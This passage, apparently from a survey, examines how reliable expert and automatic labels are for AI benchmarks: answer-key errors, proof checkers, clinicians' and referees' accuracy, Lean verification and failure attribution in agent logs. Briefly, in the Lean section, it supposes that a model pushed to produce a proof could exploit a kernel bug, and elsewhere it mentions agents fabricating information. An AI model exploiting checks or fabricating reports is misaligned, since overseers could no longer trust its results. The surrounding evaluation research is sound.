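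It is hard to say which figure is closest to the true error rate. The organisers argue that one reviewer may not know the decades-old paper that confirms an answer, which is a good reason to ask several. But an author has an interest in defending the answer, and the one reviewer who disagrees may be the only one who knows the paper that refutes it. None of these procedures can settle whether an answer is correct when the literature is unclear.

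In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a second panel review all 2,500 questions. Outside experts checked the question, the answer and the written solution, models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some questions needed only a better solution or a formatting fix, and many of the uncertain ones were in fields where the panel couldn't verify an answer, so these counts don't show that three quarters of the answers were wrong.

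One revised question concerns speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the target accepts when both are the same model. The official answer was "less than always", because of tiny numerical differences between chips' calculations. The panel changed it to "always". In theory, the chance of acceptance is the ratio of the two models' probabilities, capped at 1, and this ratio is exactly 1 for identical models. The original author was right about the hardware, but that fact did not answer the question.

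The written solutions were the least reliable part. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check, the panel rejected 66% of the solutions but only 37% of the answers. A faulty reference solution is especially harmful because it can mislead all the annotators in the same way.

### When models audit the experts

Models can now find errors that expert graders missed. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested a checker that reads a whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and rejects the proof at the first error it finds. The evaluation used IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, and counted a solution as correct only if it had received full marks.

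With GPT-5-mini, the method caught 82% of the flawed proofs, up from about 66% with a single reading. It also seemed to reject more good ones, as the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 85%. Huang and colleagues then read some of the proofs that the graders had passed and the checker had rejected:

| Model used as checker | Critical error | Minor flaw | Checker mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
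| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Objections from the three stronger models were usually correct, and those from the weakest almost never were. GPT-5-mini rejected 15% of the proofs that graders had given full marks, and half of the 20 rejected proofs that were reviewed contained a critical error. If those 20 are typical, at least 7% or 8% of the full-mark proofs are seriously wrong, and the checker accepts about 92% of the rest, compared with 85% of all full-mark proofs. With only 20 proofs reviewed, the share that is seriously wrong could easily be 4% or 11%. The reviewers had also developed the method, and they saw the checker's objection when they read each proof, which makes a borderline gap look more serious.

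An audit of this kind repairs a dataset efficiently, but it is poorly suited to estimating the dataset's error rate because it covers only proofs on which the checker and the graders disagree. Flaws that both overlooked remain. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, has the same limitation. Its corrections come from questions where one system's confident answer was marked wrong, so the overall error rate remains unknown. In about 95 further cases, a capable system's answer differed from the answer key, but the auditors left the key unchanged because they couldn't prove it wrong.

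To measure the error rate, auditors need to recheck a random sample of labels using a better method than the one that produced them. If they find 10 wrong labels in a sample of 200, the error rate is 5%, give or take 3 percentage points. But if they read the proofs no more carefully than the original graders did, they will miss the same flaws and their estimate will be too low.

### The score of a perfect checker

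Wrong labels also limit how well an automatic judge can score. Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong, and a judge with true accuracy a makes errors independently of them. The judge matches a label if both are right or both are wrong:

match rate = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 5% of the annotators' yes-or-no labels are wrong, a perfect judge agrees with 95% of the labels. A judge that is right 95% of the time agrees with 90.5% of them if its mistakes are independent of the annotators'. A judge can beat the perfect one only by repeating the annotators' mistakes. If it made exactly the same mistakes, it would agree with every label but still be right only 95% of the time.

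Label errors can also distort comparisons between models, because a wrong answer key penalises a model that answers correctly. After Zhai and colleagues corrected the text or answers of some questions, the models they tested scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on those questions. On the full set of text-only questions, Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7 points to 5. Some of the gain in scores may come from the procedure, since models helped to find the errors and suggest repairs.

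Dekoninck and colleagues describe the best models of 2025 as human-level judges of proofs. On 292 test proofs, GPT-5 matched the human label 89.3% of the time with one reading and 90.8% with a majority vote of five readings. Two human judges agreed with each other 90.4% of the time. By the formula above, GPT-5's true accuracy is about 94% with one reading and 95% with five, while the judges' 5% error rate implies 95% accuracy for them. But this assumes that GPT-5 and the judges miss different flaws. If they tend to miss the same ones, all of these accuracy estimates are too high.

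The human figure also comes from different proofs. It covers all the double-graded proofs in the corpus, while the test proofs come from a subset of mostly school-level competitions. On 560 proofs from the undergraduate Putnam competition, GPT-5 matched the human label only 83.6% of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues do not report how often two judges agreed on those proofs, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 was worse than a human judge there or the proofs were harder for everyone to grade.

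Saying that a model matches human graders means that replacing one grader with the model would change about as many verdicts as replacing that grader with a colleague. It doesn't tell us whether the model is right more or less often than the grader. An expert could find that out by checking only the proofs on which the two disagree, because when two yes-or-no verdicts agree, they are either both right or both wrong. GPT-5's single reading differed from the human label on about 31 of the 292 proofs. An expert who studied those 31 carefully, without knowing which verdict came from whom, could say which of the two was right more often. To find out how often both were wrong, the expert would also have to study a sample of the other 261.

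## Where experts themselves fail

Rechecking a disputed label only helps if the person rechecking it can tell which annotator was right. Organisers usually choose this person by credential, such as a doctorate, a medical licence or a record at mathematical olympiads. A credential shows that someone has learned the subject, but not that they can solve a particular problem or find the flaw in someone else's solution. A student who can't solve an equation may still notice that a solution divides by zero, and a professor who solves it easily may accept a bad argument because it ends in the answer she expected. Solving problems and finding flaws do support each other, though. ProcessBench's annotators hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves.

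### Clinicians and 319 hard questions

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains expert judgments of reasoning in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, a constructed language with a formal grammar. The medical part has 319 questions from MedQA, a set of five-option exam questions. Recchia and colleagues chose the questions so that a version of GPT-4 disagreed with the answer key on 80% of them, and left out any whose answer appeared on the first page of a Google search.

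Two clinicians worked on each question without seeing the answer key. They chose an answer and criticised the model's written answer. They could search the internet, and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. One was always the same medical resident, who had passed a British postgraduate exam. The other came from a pool of nine, mostly general practitioners in the UK. The resident matched the key on 52.0% of the questions, and the members of the pool matched it on 50.7% to 58.8%.

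Having a UK medical licence made no visible difference to scores. Seven of the nine people in the pool were licensed UK doctors. The other two, a doctor still completing the UK licensing process and a surgical resident from abroad, tied for the second-highest score, 57.1%. But each of them answered only 35 questions, so the standard error is about 8 percentage points and the ranking could easily be luck. If the answer key is right, the licensed doctors got nearly half of these questions wrong, even with half an hour and an internet connection.

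### Doubts about the key

On 97 questions, neither clinician's answer matched the answer key. Recchia and colleagues flagged these questions as unreliable and left them out of their evaluations. They suggest that the questions may have been too hard, the key may have been wrong, or clinicians trained in British practice may have disagreed with an American exam.

The clinicians' agreement figures make it less likely that the questions were simply too hard. The two gave the same answer on 60.8% of all 319 questions, or about 194. On the 222 questions where at least one of them matched the key, they agreed on 51.8%, or about 115. They must therefore have agreed on about 79 of the 97 questions where both contradicted the key, which is 81%. Difficulty alone would have spread their answers more widely over the four remaining options. The pattern fits better with faulty keys, shared British standards,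 or the influence of the model, whose written answer both clinicians had in front of them.

Choosing questions that a model fails also gathers faulty keys, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam, and the problem grows as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of a large set of questions, and a model matches 80% of the sound keys but none of the wrong ones. Among the questions that the model appears to fail, the share with a wrong key is

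0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.20) ≈ 13%.

If a better model matches 95% of the correct keys, the share rises to 38% because fewer questions with correct keys remain. The Google filter may have worsened the problem in MedQA, since correct answers are more likely than wrong ones to appear in search results.

### A warning about the model

After the clinicians had finished the first 149 questions, Recchia and colleagues told them that the model's answers matched the answer key on only 20% of the set. On the remaining 170, the medical resident agreed with the model less often (57.6% of the time, down from 69.1%) and with the key more often (57.6%, up from 45.6%). The doctors in the pool hardly changed, agreeing with the model 53.7% of the time before the warning and 54.1% after it.

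The comparison was not randomised. The questions with the warning all came after those without it, so the resident may have improved with practice, or the later questions may have been easier. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from one person and the two p-values are 0.037 and 0.034. The warning did not make the resident very sceptical either. Over the whole set, the resident chose the model's answer about 201 times, although it matched the key on only 64 questions.

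Recchia and colleagues then asked outside clinicians, one per question, to decide, as an automatic judge does, whether the model's solution was correct. On the 222 questions they considered reliable, these clinicians accepted 92% of the correct solutions but rejected only 44% of the flawed ones. Overall, they were right 58% of the time, while rejecting every solution unread would have been right 72% of the time. According to a model used as a grader, the outside clinicians' criticisms of flawed solutions identified the same errors as the reference clinician's in only 34% of cases.

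OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, did much better than the clinicians, with 84% of its verdicts and 66% of its criticisms matching. It may have had an unfair advantage, because MedQA has been public since 2021 and its questions could have been in the training data. Even without that comparison, it is clear that the clinicians' main weakness was accepting most of the flawed answers.

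### Programmers and an argument with the right conclusion

The programming part of FindTheFlaws more clearly separates the skill of judging a program from that of finding faults in arguments about it. Two programmers judged whether each of 648 short programs solved its problem, and had to support each verdict with test cases. They agreed on 96.6% of the programs, with a kappa of 0.93. They then read two model-written arguments about each program, one claiming that it worked and one that it didn't, and listed the faults in each argument.

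One program was supposed to print the heights of the three highest of ten mountains, but it skipped any height equal to the one before. For mountains of 900, 900 and 800 metres, it would print only 900 and 800. One argument covered the skip but had the wrong conclusion, that it was harmless, and both programmers objected. The other argument had the correct conclusion, that the program was faulty, and only one programmer criticised it, for not being specific enough.

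This example is typical. The two programmers' criticisms matched in 60% of cases when an argument reached the wrong verdict, but in only 26% when it reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning. The second figure is low partly because in most of these cases only one of them reported any fault, which is also a failure. People who could judge a program almost perfectly with the help of tests often missed or disagreed about the flaws in an argument whose conclusion they knew to be true. An annotator reading a solution with a correct final answer is in the same position.

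### Law, surgery and Lojban

For the remaining fields, models wrote 452 arguments for and against the possible answers to 113 questions. Experts read every sentence and flagged any that seemed illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously wrong. Two people reviewed each sentence in surgery and Lojban, and three in law.

| Field | Sentences | Nobody objected | One objected | At least two objected |
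|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 268 | 44% | 17% | 39% |
| Evidence law | 254 | 41% | 23% | 36% |
| Lojban | 1,938 | 27% | 16% | 57% |
| Surgery | 2,383 | 55% | 20% | 25% |

For between 16% and 23% of sentences, one reviewer objected and the other did not. The disagreement looks larger when sentences that nobody questioned are left out. In surgery, only one reviewer objected to 44% of the 1,077 sentences that drew any objection. Kappa was 0.58 in surgery, 0.66 in Lojban and between 0.51 and 0.53 for the pairs of lawyers. Part of the disagreement comes from the instructions, because "misleading" leaves much more to the reader's judgment than "false". Part may come from the reviewers' backgrounds, since in surgery one was a surgical resident and the other a general practitioner.

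Recchia and colleagues excluded from their model tests any sentence that only one reviewer had objected to. The remaining labels were more reliable, but experts still disputed some of them. When three other clinicians reviewed 168 surgery sentences on which the original pair had agreed, their majority verdict matched the pair's 91% of the time.

One reviewer challenged 18 of the 48 Lojban questions, even though the language's formal grammar should have made this the easiest field to settle. Each question asked which of two sentences was grammatical. A program had generated one of them and a parser had confirmed that it followed the formal grammar, while the other was a scrambled version. The reviewer argued that both sentences in the challenged questions broke certain rules. The other reviewer, who had chaired the committee that defines the language, replied that speakers disagree about whether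 breaking such rules makes a sentence ungrammatical, a question the parser could not settle.

### How closely mathematicians check

Mathematicians hold arguments to a stricter standard of proof than doctors or lawyers do, but they don't always read closely enough to apply it. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reviews what is known about refereeing, the expert review that journals request before publication. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson wrote that, in his opinion, most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Editors of leading journals told one researcher that they first collect quick opinions on a paper's importance. The check for correctness comes later, takes a long time and does not guarantee that the paper is correct.

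An author's strong reputation can make readers less careful. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his papers was false. He concluded that such errors survive because nobody checks the hard technical arguments of an author they trust. Refereeing worked much better for Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, where questions from the referee Nick Katz exposed a gap in 1993, but few papers get such a good referee or so much attention from the field. Even years of refereeing can leave some doubt, as with Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, whose referees reported that they were 99% certain.

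Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, adds a case of his own. He had submitted a paper claiming to prove that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer declined to look for an error, explaining that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a subtle one and that few number theorists would agree to search for it. The paper did have a gap, but the reviewer had predicted this from earlier attempts and did not identify which step was wrong. In annotation terms, the reviewer supplied a correct outcome label but no process label.

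### Thirty referees for 39 solutions

Perhaps a few dozen people in the world can properly check a solution to a research problem. First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, has tried to recruit them. In February 2026 it released ten unpublished research questions but did not grade the answers (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). For a second round in June, it ran four AI systems on ten new problems and brought 30 referees to Harvard for two days to grade the results (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*).

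The people who wrote the problems had suggested referees from their own fields. Two or three referees read each solution, which was labelled with an animal name instead of the name of the system that wrote it, and graded it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or to be rejected. Some referees asked where minor revisions end and major ones begin. The organisers told them to count revisions as minor if they were so confident that a competent colleague could fix the gap that they wouldn't need to see the correction. This replaces a vague question about severity with one that a referee can answer, although the answer still depends on how much the referee trusts the colleague.

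The editors combined the reports into one verdict per solution. Of the 39 solutions, 5 were essentially flawless, 12 needed minor revisions, 3 needed major ones and 19 failed. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution in the top two grades.

Most of the disagreements recorded in the published summaries concern severity. One referee found a solution in computability theory essentially flawless, while another asked for minor revisions to the wording. The most difficult case was a solution about matroids, abstract structures that generalise linear independence. It relied on a "fact" that it attributed to the literature, but one of the cited sources proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. All the referees found this gap. They thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and they debated whether the solution deserved rejection or major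 revisions. Their verdicts depended on how hard they thought the gap would be to fill. Referees could ask one another mathematical questions, so their reports were not fully independent.

A good mathematician from another field could have missed many of the errors. Solutions often treated routine steps in great detail and then passed over the hardest step with a phrase such as "standard arguments". Several also cited papers for results that the papers don't contain. On a geometry problem by Larry Guth, one system cited an earlier paper of Guth's for a theorem that doesn't exist and was essentially the statement it had to prove. A reader who trusted the citation would have found the deduction short and valid.

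Another solution, to a problem about a random process that evolves in time, cited a theorem that guarantees a property almost everywhere but used it as if the property held everywhere. That difference was the whole difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would struggle to isolate this error. However carefully referees follow the logic from line to line, they have to know or look up what the cited theorem says to catch it.

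Labels like these are valuable because they are hard to get. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test of automatic proof checkers that reuses the referees' reports. The test's creators discarded one system's solutions because they contained so many errors, which left about 30 proofs. With so few proofs, a single mistaken verdict changes a checker's accuracy by more than 3 percentage points.

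In First Proof's third round, held in October, two or three referees again read each submission. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, and the academic system ProofCouncil solved nine. Results like ProofCouncil's make human checking harder to evaluate, because a referee who approved all ten of its solutions without reading them would have been right about nine of them.

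### The flood of autumn 2026

In the same month, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models. That is more than 18 times the number of solutions that First Proof's 30 referees had spent two days reviewing, and many of the papers address questions that only a few specialists understand. Referees could not review the papers before the release, so much of the discussion turned to the accompanying computer code.

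Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by software, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel does this checking. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes in a Xena post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), that around 45% of OpenAI's papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without code because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a tired reader can miss but the kernel would catch.

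But code that passes the kernel may prove something other than what the paper claims. Buzzard, in a post quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), counts around 38 cases, among 290 theorems with Lean code, in which the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4, an impressive result, though a smaller one. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems. A reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could still have been misled about roughly 13% of the 290 theorems.

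### How a proof too long to read was checked

The clearest example of what a machine check can do is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced with Claude and released on 20 November 2026. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. He had not published a written proof because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). A referee who checked ten pages every working day would need about a hundred years.

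The Lean community confirmed the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had examined it long before.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it on their own machines and got the same exported proof.
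3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared the two.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers by other programmers in other languages.

The fourth check matters because Lean's kernel had a bug earlier in the year that could have let a false proof through, and a model pushed to produce a proof might exploit such a bug. Two of the additional checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

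On the same day, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft of a proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without Lean. Torres reports that readers who used AI models found problems in it within hours. Its checkers had to search the whole draft for flaws, whereas people checking Alpöge's proof could concentrate on one short definition because the programs handled everything except the first check.

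### What the formal statement leaves to people

The Riemann hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, have real part ½. The function is undefined at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the library's definition produced one that nobody had deliberately chosen. Fukui recounts that Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg noticed that this could matter. If the value had been 0, then the number 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason that has nothing to do with mathematics. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current formal statement excludes the number 1.

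Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published their formal statement of the hypothesis, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 16 months before the proof appeared. They had no proof to defend, and other experts had time to look for mistakes. A statement that comes from the same model as the proof needs more suspicion. If its assumptions contradict each other, for example by requiring a number to be both even and odd, then any conclusion follows and the kernel will accept the proof. Google DeepMind says that the kernel has checked every proof in *Formal Papers*, its collection of formalised research, but that humans still need to verify whether the formal statements are faithful to the original papers.

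Checking a statement takes less time than checking a proof, but fewer people have the necessary combination of skills. The reader has to know the mathematics well enough to notice a wrong definition and Lean well enough to read the definition correctly. As with graders, two readers with the same blind spot can approve the same wrong statement.

Formalisation can also locate an error, though less directly than an annotator does. Fukui's reviewer had advised him to write his magic-square argument in Lean. He had never used it, so AI agents did most of the typing. Several parts passed, but Lean accepted the last step only if he stated one claim as an explicit assumption, and he then saw that his 60 pages contained no proof of it. The manuscript had shown that a certain polynomial was not the square of another polynomial, but the argument needed the stronger claim that the polynomial's values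 are never square numbers. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number. Fukui still had to find where the manuscript had skipped the missing claim.

Machine checking can therefore replace an expert's verdict on a whole proof, provided that somebody has checked the statement. It doesn't directly label the steps of a model's written reasoning. The person or model translating the text into Lean may repair a faulty step without saying so, and the formal proof will then pass although the original contains an error. Machine checking also works only where the truth of a conclusion depends solely on definitions and logic. It could not have settled the 97 medical questions on which both clinicians contradicted the answer key, because the answers depend on evidence about patients and on which country's guidelines apply.

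## Long reasoning traces and agent transcripts

Most of the solutions discussed so far go straight from the problem to the answer. Current reasoning models first write thousands of words in which they try an approach, check it and start again. Agents, models that act through tools such as a browser or a terminal, also leave a log of tool calls and their results. In both cases, the model may later correct its first error, so a first-error label can mark a mistake that did not affect the result.

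### From steps to sections

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long traces in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The traces average 4,418 tokens (words or parts of words), and the longest has 13,246. Splitting such a trace at blank lines produces far too many steps for an annotator, many of which contribute little. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 group the steps into sections, each covering one subtask, such as analysing the problem or checking a result. Traces average 16 sections.

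Annotators answered four questions about each section:

- Does it introduce a new approach?
- Does it help to reach the right answer?
- Does it contain an error, and if so, at which step does the first one occur and what is the correction?
- Does the model reconsider earlier work here, and is it right to?

Annotators therefore look for the first error in each section separately, so an error that the model corrects in section 3 doesn't keep them from recording a fatal one in section 12. They still don't record a second error within the same section.

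In models from around the start of 2025, on average 27% of the reasoning was redundant and about two thirds of the reflections were useless. A reflection counts as effective only if it leads to the right answer, so a careful check may count as useless if the attempt later fails for another reason. Three annotators and two reviewers handled each trace, but He and colleagues do not report an agreement rate or how long each trace took.

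### Failures that cost little

Some failures that annotators can find in a long trace hardly affect the answer. *ARBOR* measures this on logic puzzles, block-stacking plans and the 24 Game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. A model labels what each step does, and a program arranges the steps in a tree of intermediate results and open approaches. Because the program can determine which solutions are correct, it can check whether an approach that the reasoning model gave up could still have succeeded.

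Four language-model researchers, all unpaid volunteers, then marked the flags on 422 cards as confirmed, rejected or undecided. Some of the cards came from simpler detection methods. The table gives their verdicts on ARBOR's own cards, excluding the undecided ones. The last column gives the factor by which the odds of a wrong answer change when a trace contains the failure, compared with traces of the same length on the same task. A value of 1 means no change, and a range covers several subtypes.

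| Stated failure | Confirmed by annotators | Odds ratio of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats earlier work | 28 of 44 | 0.37–1.28 |
| Abandons an approach that could still work | 14 of 44 | 1.07–1.24 |
| Keeps searching after finding a correct solution | 33 of 43 | 0.08 |
| Derives something its earlier results rule out | 27 of 34 | 2.90 |
| Wrongly rejects an option or misjudges a check | 8 of 11 | 0.87–1.70 |

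An unsupported derivation nearly triples the odds of a wrong answer. Abandoning a workable approach barely changes them, but it wastes effort. When the model abandoned a case it had assumed, it typically spent about a fifth of the trace elsewhere. The odds ratio of 0.08 is unsurprising because those traces already contain a correct solution. All the odds ratios come from automatic flags on one small model, Qwen3-8B. Annotators rejected about two thirds of the flags for abandonment, so the figures in that row partly describe behavior that isn't abandonment.

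Abandonment is hard to judge because the text rarely shows whether the approach could still have worked. For the 11 cards that annotators had left undecided for this reason, the organisers showed them the history of the abandoned approach and the program's verdict on it. The annotators then settled 9 of the 11 and agreed with the program on 7. Because they had seen its verdict first, this is weak evidence that the program is right. Only one person read each card, so agreement between annotators can't be calculated.

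The cards can also be used to test process reward models on this kind of text. Annotators confirmed an error in only 4 of 43 steps that one such model had scored lowest. The model was trained on mathematics, so its poor performance may be partly due to the traces being about puzzles.

### The decisive error in an agent's log

An agent's failure usually has an observable result, such as a wrong booking or a failed software test, and annotators work backwards from it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting that one action, and letting the later actions adjust, would turn the failed run into a successful one. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest gets the label.

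The Who&When dataset contains 184 logs of failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Each label names one agent and one step. The label's definition describes an experiment, but the three experts who labelled the logs had to imagine its outcome. They also had to visit the websites the agents had used, because the logs didn't always show whether information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. When a log contained several mistakes, they had to pick the most severe, even if it wasn't the earliest.

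The work took the three experts 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log. They were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their own labels and discussed these until they all agreed.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit condition for repaired errors, under which the label goes to the earliest decisive error that is still unrepaired when the run ends. In one of its logs, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly lodging prices as totals for two nights. A later check corrected a sum in the food and activities budget but not the lodging total. The label goes to the step that misread the price rather than to the checks that missed the error. If one agent gives a wrong instruction and another carries it out faithfully, the label goes to the instruction.

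Omissions fit this scheme badly. Suppose an agent has to book a refundable room and never opens the cancellation terms. Each recorded action may be reasonable, and an annotator could blame the search that left out the condition, the booking itself or the final report that the task was complete. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had annotators write down what the agent should have done at each failing step, which at least records the missing action.

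A single label also can't show whether the agent noticed its mistake. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, annotators mark the root cause and the step at which the agent first explicitly recognises its failure. The distance between these points measures the delay, and it has no value if the agent never notices. An agent can also recognise a failure without repairing it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that models labelling whole debates struggled to tell whether a later response had fixed an earlier mistake.

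### How far annotators agree on the cause

For LongRCA Bench, 22 graduate students in computer science labelled failed runs averaging 156 recorded steps. Among 310 pairs of independent labels, 40.3% agreed on the exact step and 50.3% were within five steps of each other, but 38.1% were more than 20 steps apart. Annotators who differ by that much probably have different explanations of the failure, so defining step boundaries more carefully would not improve their agreement much.

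If annotators agree only when both are right, and their errors are independent, a single annotator's accuracy p satisfies p² = 0.403, so p is about 63%. This assumes that each failure has one correct label. Two experts reviewed the annotators' disagreements, and the organisers removed 60 of 1,200 runs because the evidence was unclear or a label was invalid. The best of six automatic methods, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, matched the final label on 24.1% of the full set.

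Agreement can be much higher on other tasks. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the critical error in each run. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.91 on customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench. It was 0.67 on programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, even after excluding 24 of the 110 runs because no two annotators had chosen the same step. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 for coding agents, but both annotators started from labels drafted by a model.

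Annotators can find it harder to agree on how an agent failed than on what harm it did. Three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe runs for *ATBench* (2026). Each student's labels matched the final labels in 80% to 88% of cases for the harm done, but in only 60% to 72% for how the agent failed.

In and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement about causes is legitimate. They recruited three experts, screened them with interviews and trial annotations, and had each of them mark every step of 289 logs as failing or not. The experts differed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to write code. Each blames a different step, and correcting either might have saved the run. The dataset therefore keeps all the labels and ranks steps by the share of experts who marked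 them. (An earlier dataset, MAST, avoids the problem by naming failures in a whole run without locating them.)

The argument is convincing where any one of several changes could have rescued the run, but experts also overlook things in a long log. If only one of three experts marked a step, that expert may have a different idea of good strategy, or the other two may have missed an error. The share of experts who marked the step can't distinguish these cases, so their written reasons matter. Someone debugging the system can start at the top of the ranking. A fair test of an automatic judge is harder to construct, because a judge that repeats one expert's mistake would get credit for it.

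Annotators can also mark every error instead of choosing one as the cause. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) divides logs into spans, each recording one operation such as a model call or a tool call. Its annotators found 841 errors in 148 logs and noted the category, evidence and impact of each. Labelling took 30 to 40 minutes per log, and checking brought the total to about 110 to 120 minutes. The annotators did not verify information outside the log, which would have taken longer.

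Instead of an agreement coefficient, Deshpande and colleagues report that reviewers changed just over 5% of spans (about 62 of 1,141), which they interpret as high agreement. The percentage is low partly because most spans contain no error. At the full dataset's error rates, the reviewed logs would contain about 360 faulty spans, so reviewers made roughly one change for every six faulty spans. A reviewer who sees an existing label is also likely to disagree with it less often than an independent annotator would.

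Reviewing proposed labels can be faster than finding errors from scratch. In *Counsel* (2026), people checking errors flagged by a judge model took about 20 minutes per log for τ-bench and 30 for data-analysis code. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers of industrial agents took 8 to 12 minutes to decide whether a log contained fabricated information and where it started. These times come from different kinds of log, so they don't show how much time a model's suggestions save.

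### Which sentences influence later ones

To trace an error through a long text, a reader has to know which steps the later ones depend on. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell. They used 30 traces in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had correctly solved grade-school word problems. To find out what influenced a given sentence, they did the following:

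1. Delete one earlier sentence and leave everything else in place.
2. Have the model write the target sentence again, with random sampling turned off.
3. Have another model rate how similar the new sentence is to the old one, from 0 to 10.
4. Count the deleted sentence as influential if the rating is 2 or lower, and as not influential if it is 8 or higher.

Each question listed four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target sentence. As a hint, participants also saw how the target sentence would begin if the influential one were missing. The 80 participants had at least a bachelor's degree and spoke English as their first language. They answered 50 questions each and got 29% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant got 48%. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than others, and neither did those who already knew about reasoning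 traces.

Even when at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, as happened on 25 questions, that choice was right only 40% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42%). Accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces but 20.9% on Qwen-3's. The second figure is below chance, so participants were probably following misleading cues in the text.

In one of the test's questions, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The influential sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model starts by considering what to find first. A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres, but deleting that one changes little because the model can still read the number in the problem.

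Levy and colleagues show only that people, even with a hint, can rarely tell from the text what the model's next sentence depended on. The 29% doesn't mean that readers misunderstood the arithmetic. They may have known which facts supported the target sentence, but the test asked what led the model to write it at that point. A deletion test can also miss an influence when the same information appears twice.

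A decisive-error label requires a similar causal judgment. Agent logs sometimes make this easier because they record the consequences of actions. If an agent deletes a file and later commands fail because the file is missing, the deletion clearly caused the failures. It is much less certain whether a different plan at step 20 would have made the run succeed. To find out, organisers would have to correct the step and rerun the agent, preferably several times.

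### Valid steps and faithful steps

Most annotators judge whether a step is valid, meaning that it is correct and follows from what came before. The test by Levy and colleagues instead concerns whether a step is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the answer. Annotators who know the subject can check validity from the text, but the text alone can't establish faithfulness.

The *CoT Faithfulness Annotation Guidelines* describe a way around this. The organisers ask a model a question and add a hint that points to a wrong and implausible answer. For example, they ask who won the most medals at the 1988 Olympics and add that a professor said Michael Phelps, who was three years old at the time. If the model answers "Phelps", the hint almost certainly caused that answer.

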